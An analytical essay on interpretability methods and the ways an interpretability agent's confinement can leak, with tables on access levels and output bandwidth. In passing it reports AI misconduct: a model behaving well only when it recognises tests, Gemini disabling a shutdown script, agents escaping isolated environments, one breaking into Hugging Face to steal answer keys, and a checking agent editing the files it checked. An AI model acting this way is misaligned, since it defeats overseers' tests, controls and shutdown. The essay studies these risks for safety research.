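Learners differ in what they are ready to understand. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) therefore propose explanation as a conversation in which the model works out what the user knows and adapts to it, as a good teacher would. For example, it might design puzzles for a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions.

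Kim and colleagues call the method "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the user's replies are part of it, and they say this limits automated evaluation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the interpretation is hard to reproduce because it depends on the path the conversation takes. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can check.

They also accept that a conversation may miss important behaviors, and they consider direct inspection better suited to high-stakes work on models that may deceive. Another drawback is that their method gives the model the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out of AI systems.

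Describing part of a network in ordinary language requires information from outside the weights, although the explainer often already has that information from its training. A mathematically defined property, such as an attention head's copying score, does not require it. A confined system could also explain a network to another copy of itself, but someone has to test what people can now do to find out whether it has explained the network to them.

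### Which parts matter

The argument from relevance would hold even if people fully understood a complete account. A commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, made this argument about alignment, which they described as a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. Following an instruction literally can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model.

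A complete account of a large network would be too detailed to use, so someone has to decide which details to leave out based on what the account is for. An engineer trying to speed up a hospital chatbot and a pharmacist worried about wrong doses would keep different details. Nothing in the computation makes one selection more correct than the other.

Replies on ARC's behalf elsewhere in the discussion suggest that a person can choose the question once and leave the rest to calculation. If a chess network sometimes deliberately plays worse than it can, ARC's method would never report that it is not "trying". But someone could ask how likely the network is to win the current game, and a good estimate would fall whenever it was not trying. Similarly, no one has to define a takeover attempt. Someone could ask how likely it is that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated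 an incident, and ARC expects this probability to jump when an attempt begins.

This is a good answer because the person asking does not need to know which parts of the network matter. A part matters to the extent that it changes the probability they ask about. The engineer and the pharmacist would ask different questions and so get different selections of parts.

It works best when the question has an exact definition, as winning at chess does. Estimating what investigators would find "horribly wrong" means predicting human judgement, which requires information about people and the world. The estimate could also miss a takeover that investigators would fail to notice. One reply suggests asking about an investigation with all AI shut down, but calls even this "far from bulletproof". The commenter had already accepted that calculation could give strong assurance about well-specified rules,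 such as never taking an irreversible action without confirmation, but objected that such rules leave out much of what people care about.

People also have to think of the right question. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for flattery when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. So people may have to add questions as they find new uses for a model and new faults in it. The argument from relevance shows that people have to choose the questions, but not that they have to help answer them.

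### Judging a method by its results

Nanda and colleagues build this outside choice into their research method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety and choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress toward that goal. For example, if researchers want to identify hidden goals in future AI systems, the proxy task could be finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a current model. Researchers then try the simplest methods first and keep whatever works.

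Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, which could confound the result. They think this is unlikely, but the 8% does not directly measure how the model behaves in use.

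The team also criticizes its own earlier work. For much of 2024 it studied SAEs and measured how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features, but it was unclear what an improvement on this measure meant. The team learned more by testing a prediction, which proved mostly false, that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data.

Internal methods are not always necessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, it appeared to be protecting itself. The team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

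Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly write that they should lie, and then miss strategic deception. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether doing well on the task still means progress toward the goal.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with a defense of full reverse engineering, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioral experiments to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing. Mechanistic understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behavior, as when a scheming model acts just like an honest one. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better tell when it will stop working on future models.

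Gao's measures of success are mostly internal checks. One is to replace a network's activations with those predicted from explanations and see whether it still performs as well. Gao says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao cites OpenAI's sparse networks, in which about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behavior roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John task, but acknowledges that these networks are hard to compare with ordinary ones because OpenAI trained them to be interpretable.

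A commenter replied that people can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. To answer even one question with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could change the answer. This is a serious problem for guarantees, but it doesn't refute Gao's claim that partial mechanistic knowledge can distinguish between hypotheses that can't be distinguished by behavior.

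Later events have supported parts of both positions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from full understanding toward present-day safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behavior, but it may therefore become less informative, and the need for methods that examine its internals may grow.

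*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to understand a network, and people ask it questions whose answers they can often test. In one design, the assistant's first part compresses the network's activations into a short list of concepts, and its second part must answer from that list alone. The assistant resembles the imaginary system with its own vocabulary, except that it is trained to make its knowledge usable. It is not confined to the weights, because it is trained on web text and its questions come from people.

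Gao's internal checks are easier to run inside closed materials than most proxy tasks, but they still measure performance on chosen texts, and passing them would not show which behaviors matter. Nanda and colleagues' approach therefore has an advantage for deciding whether to trust a model in use, because researchers choose the inputs, words and purposes openly. Its weakness is that it assumes success on the proxy will carry over, which researchers cannot confirm from the weights.

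### How much each question needs from outside

The table gives the lowest access level at which an agent could in principle answer each question. The levels run from 1 (the weights alone) to 4 (human labels, planted answers and records of use).

| Question | Lowest level | What has to come from outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Does this head copy? | 1 | A definition of copying |
| Does this abbreviation change the recommended dose? | 2 | The idea of testing it |
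| Which connections does the network rely on in ordinary text? | 3 | A collection of ordinary text |
| Does this label predict the neuron's activations in web text? | 3 | Passages, and a scorer that knows the words |
| Is this label right? | 4 | People's judgement of what the word covers |
| How often has the chatbot given wrong doses at this hospital? | 4 | Records of its answers, and the correct doses |
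| Is this model safe to use? | 4, plus a decision | Expected uses, the harms that count, and how much risk people will accept |

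## How the confinement leaks

A question about a network can come from outside it and still be answered from the weights alone. For example, someone has to define copying, but whether a head copies depends only on its weights. The confinement leaks when the answer also comes from outside the network, or when the work affects something outside it.

These are two separate kinds of leak. With an evidence leak, an agent gets its answer from something other than the subject network, so a correct answer no longer shows that the agent has studied it. With an isolation leak, the work has effects in the outside world. A setup can have either one without the other:

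| | Answer comes from the network | Answer comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No outside effects | A program computes a copying score on a disconnected machine | An agent on a disconnected machine recites a circuit from a published paper |
| Outside effects | An agent finds and repairs a fault, and engineers release the edited weights | An agent breaks into another computer to get the answer key |

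The two leaks therefore need separate remedies. For example, giving the agent a neural network that nobody has written about does not cut off its internet access.

### Answers that come from outside the file

Haklay and colleagues ran Claude without a search tool, so it could not look up the papers whose circuits it was explaining, but it still remembered the Mary-and-John circuit. They also say that researchers have studied only a few circuits closely, so an agent with general knowledge of the field can often guess what a component does.

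Bayes' rule shows how a guess can end up looking like a finding:

odds after the experiment = odds before × (probability of the result if the guess is true / probability if it is false)

Only the last factor depends on the subject network. Suppose an agent's reading makes it 90% sure (odds of 9 to 1) that a certain head copies names. It then runs an experiment whose result is three times as likely if the head does something else. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the agent is still 75% sure. It reports that the head copies names, although its only experiment pointed the other way. Reporting the last factor separately would show readers how much the network contributed, but language models rarely reason with explicit numbers.

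The example texts can leak as well. According to Neuronpedia, the usual automatic labels describe the pattern that some text snippets share. An explainer may therefore describe the snippets instead of the network, as happened with the first label for Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's informal-French feature.

Neuronpedia also offers labels from activation verbalizers, models that turn activations directly into words, so nobody has to choose passages or word a prompt. But a verbalizer is still a language model trained on people's writing. In one example, a verbalizer based on Google's Gemma gave a feature much the same label as Google's Gemini had. This agreement is only weak confirmation, since two models from one company may share errors.

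File names can reveal even more. The command that loads ARC's 10-weight network is "zoo_2nd_argmax(2, 2)". "Argmax" is the standard term for the position of the largest value, so the command reveals the network's task, and the two numbers are its neuron count and list length. An agent that saw the command could describe the network without opening the file, much as the input labels on the MIT team's game networks revealed part of each game. Renaming the file fixes this. The shapes of the weight matrices also contain hints, but using them is fair because they are part of the object under study.

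An agent needs some outside information to interpret a language model's weights. The weights refer to tokens by number, and a separate table links each number to a piece of text. Without that table, the agent could find that a head copies token 500 but not that token 500 is "Mary".

One way to detect an evidence leak is to change the network so that the answer the agent remembers becomes wrong. Ahmed did this by moving an image classifier's vehicle classes to new positions, and Claude still named the classes in the standard order. The method works only if someone already suspects what the agent is remembering.

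### People in the weights

The smallest network in ARC's AlgZoo collection has eight weights. Like a chatbot, it can sit frozen in a file, but the two hold very different amounts of information. To measure how much a network can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Models in the GPT family stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the two networks could hold

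8 × 3.6 ≈ 29 bits

7 billion × 3.6 ≈ 25 billion bits

if the chatbot has 7 billion weights. The first figure is enough for about three words, and the second is about three gigabytes.

Both figures are extrapolations, because the models in the study had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. The rate also varies with the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different family of transformers. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, the chatbot could store more than five billion bits, and the small network only about six bits.

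The eight-weight network learned from lists of numbers, so none of its few bits are about people. Chatbots learn from human writing, and several studies have looked for knowledge of people in such models. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gave a language model 1,034 prompts, each in two versions that differed in a gender-associated way of writing, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes could tell the two styles apart with more than 96% accuracy through layer 28, but their best accuracy at telling whether the name signed at the end was a man's or a woman's was 71.7%. The model's answers were affected by the style but not by the name. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used probes on models that handle both images and text, and found activations that separate true beliefs from false ones.

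A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task with a classifier that used only words and short strings of letters, with no language model. It scored 98% on age, the same as the probe, and 92% on gender, where the probe scored 94%. Since the users' wording alone predicted age and gender about as well as the probes did, the probes' accuracy could not show whether the model had such a representation.

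Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, which worked better than asking the model directly. The decoders also predicted how editing the model's internals would change its behavior, so the decoders had probably found something the model uses. These beliefs can do harm. For example, a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears.

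An agent can also get this knowledge without probes, because a frozen chatbot can still answer questions. An agent at access level 2 could ask it what makes a report convincing to human reviewers. It could also ask about published interpretability research, which would open an evidence leak through the subject network itself. The eight-weight network can't be questioned this way because it only takes in and returns numbers.

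So an agent that studies a chatbot has access to the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep out of AI systems. This matters little if the agent is a language model, since it already knows a lot about people. It matters more for a system deliberately kept ignorant of people, such as one trained only on mathematics. That system could safely study the eight-weight network, but studying a chatbot might teach it about people.

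### How much a report can carry

Interpretability is useful only if someone receives the results, so at least one path has to lead out. Its width can vary enormously. A message of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, and ten bits are enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024. At ten bits a word, some possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A pass/fail verdict | log₂ 2 | 1 |
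| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | log₂ 101 | About 7 |
| A verdict with five reasons from a fixed list of 1,000 | 1 + log₂(number of ways to choose 5 from 1,000) | About 44 |
| A 26,000-word essay | 26,000 × 10 | 260,000 |
| New values for the 131,072 weights in Astra's edit of Qwen | 131,072 × 16 | 2.1 million |
| Ten-word labels for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | 307,200 × 10 × 10 | 31 million |

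The row for Astra's edit assumes 16 bits per weight. The table counts only the intended message, not side channels such as Lampson's bill.

Narrow outputs are easier to supervise. Spending ten seconds on each of the 307,200 labels would take one person about 850 hours, or 21 working weeks, so mistaken or slanted labels could easily go unnoticed. A system with a good model of its readers could also influence them more through 31 million bits of labels than through a one-bit answer.

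But the number of bits limits only how much a message can convey. Its effects depend more on what readers do with it. A single "pass" could lead a company to release a model to millions of people. The essay in the table is the same length as Cammarata's. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata's essay set off a wide debate about whether language models could be easier to monitor and control than people had thought.

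Narrowing the output also limits what people can learn from it. Suppose an agent finds that the hospital chatbot recommends the wrong dose when a message contains an old abbreviation. A bare verdict of "fail" would keep the chatbot out of use, but the hospital would not learn that it could simply ban the abbreviation. It also could not check the verdict without the reasons. A fixed list of reasons would help only if somebody had thought to include unusual abbreviations.

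For exactly defined quantities, such as ARC's estimates of accuracy, a narrow output sacrifices much less, because anyone can check the number by running the network. A verdict of "safe" has no such test, so people need to see the reasoning behind it, which takes more bits.

Some researchers have deliberately widened the output. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *LatentQA* that most interpretability methods produce circuits, vectors or single numbers, which people cannot immediately interpret. They trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. It can, for example, uncover the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a similar system that found the secret word in a model trained to hint at the word without stating it. Such answers are far more informative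 than a score, but they could also expose confidential instructions, which would be an isolation leak even if every answer were correct.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) instead puts a narrow channel inside the system by making an assistant answer from a short list of concepts. This limits what the assistant learns from the network, but its answers are still free text. The assistant is also a language model trained partly on web text, so it can fill gaps in the list with its own knowledge. The design makes it easier to see what an answer could be based on, but it does not close either kind of leak.

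Edited weights can affect people who never read a report. Once a company deploys an edited network, the edit can change its answers to every user. This leak is easy to avoid when the aim is only to explain the network, because the edits can stay on a working copy.

### Code, accelerators and connections

An agent also needs tools, and these can give it a way out of the confinement even when the research question does not require one. Haklay and colleagues' agent could only name one of four tools and supply the settings, and a separate program ran the experiment and returned the result. MAIA and HYVE write their own code, which allows more kinds of experiment but also more kinds of unintended action.

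Even the restricted agent depended on a network connection. Haklay and colleagues used Claude through an online service, so they had to send their experimental results to Anthropic's model and receive its responses over the internet. Studying large networks also requires accelerators, specialized chips that researchers often rent in remote data centers.

In 2026 several agents acted outside the environments their developers had intended for them. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Scientific American*) describes the best-known case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software vulnerabilities, in an environment it meant to isolate. An agent got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's hidden answers. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials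 and a limited set of internal datasets.

Both kinds of leak happened at once. The agent affected another company's computers, and any score based on the stolen answers would not measure its ability to solve the test.

An OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). A British safety evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites during tests and internal use. In response, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern wrote in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal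 Tests* (2026).

These incidents show that a developer's intention to isolate an agent is poor evidence that the agent is isolated. They can't be used to estimate how often an interpretability agent would leave its environment, because none of the agents is known to have been doing interpretability. The Hugging Face case is especially hard to generalize from, because breaking into software was the skill under test and OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block it.

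An interpretability agent could have a similar incentive. If researchers score it against a planted answer, they have to store the answer key somewhere, and the agent could take a shortcut by reading a copy within its reach. Bai and colleagues' checking agent took a different shortcut by editing the files it was supposed to check.

Interpretability seems to have played no part in the investigation either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the word "interpretability" appears in neither the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, nor OpenAI's own 51-page report. A frozen network is convenient to study only for people with access to its weights, and METR's investigators could not even query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

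### Which leaks would remain

To decide whether a leak is inherent, we can ask whether the task would survive without it. The table applies this test.

| Leak | What it damages | Would the task survive without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling file names and input labels | Evidence | Yes, after renaming them |
| Memory of published answers | Evidence | Yes, on networks nobody has written about |
| The explainer's knowledge of human words | Evidence | For calculations, but not for labels in ordinary language |
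| Passages from the web | Evidence | For questions at levels 1 and 2, but not for questions about ordinary text |
| The subject network's knowledge of people | Isolation, if the agent uses it to influence readers | For networks that learned only from numbers, but not for chatbots |
| People acting on the report | Isolation | No, if the work is to be useful |
| Deployment of edited weights | Isolation | Yes, if the aim is only to explain |
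| An internet connection | Isolation | Yes, once all the files are on one machine |

People act on the report in every useful version of the task, and this is the only leak that all useful versions share. A program that calculates the accuracy of an eight-weight network and prints one number could avoid all the others. An agent that explains a chatbot to people in ordinary language needs to know human words, usually needs passages of ordinary text, and studies a network full of knowledge about people. Removing these leaks would require changing what the agent is trying to find out.

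The internet connection is the clearest example of a leak caused by the setup. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security start-up Abundant Security, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap its test, that is, physically separate the machines from every outside network. Air-gapping suits interpretability better than most agent work, because the subject network, the passages and the software can all be copied onto the machines in advance.

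The explainer is harder to move onto an air-gapped machine, because many of the best interpretability agents run on closed models such as Claude and GPT, whose developers do not share the weights. If a company wants one of these models to study its own network on such a machine, either the company or the model's developer has to give the other its weights. Otherwise, the company has to use its own model as the explainer, or an open-weight model that may be less capable.
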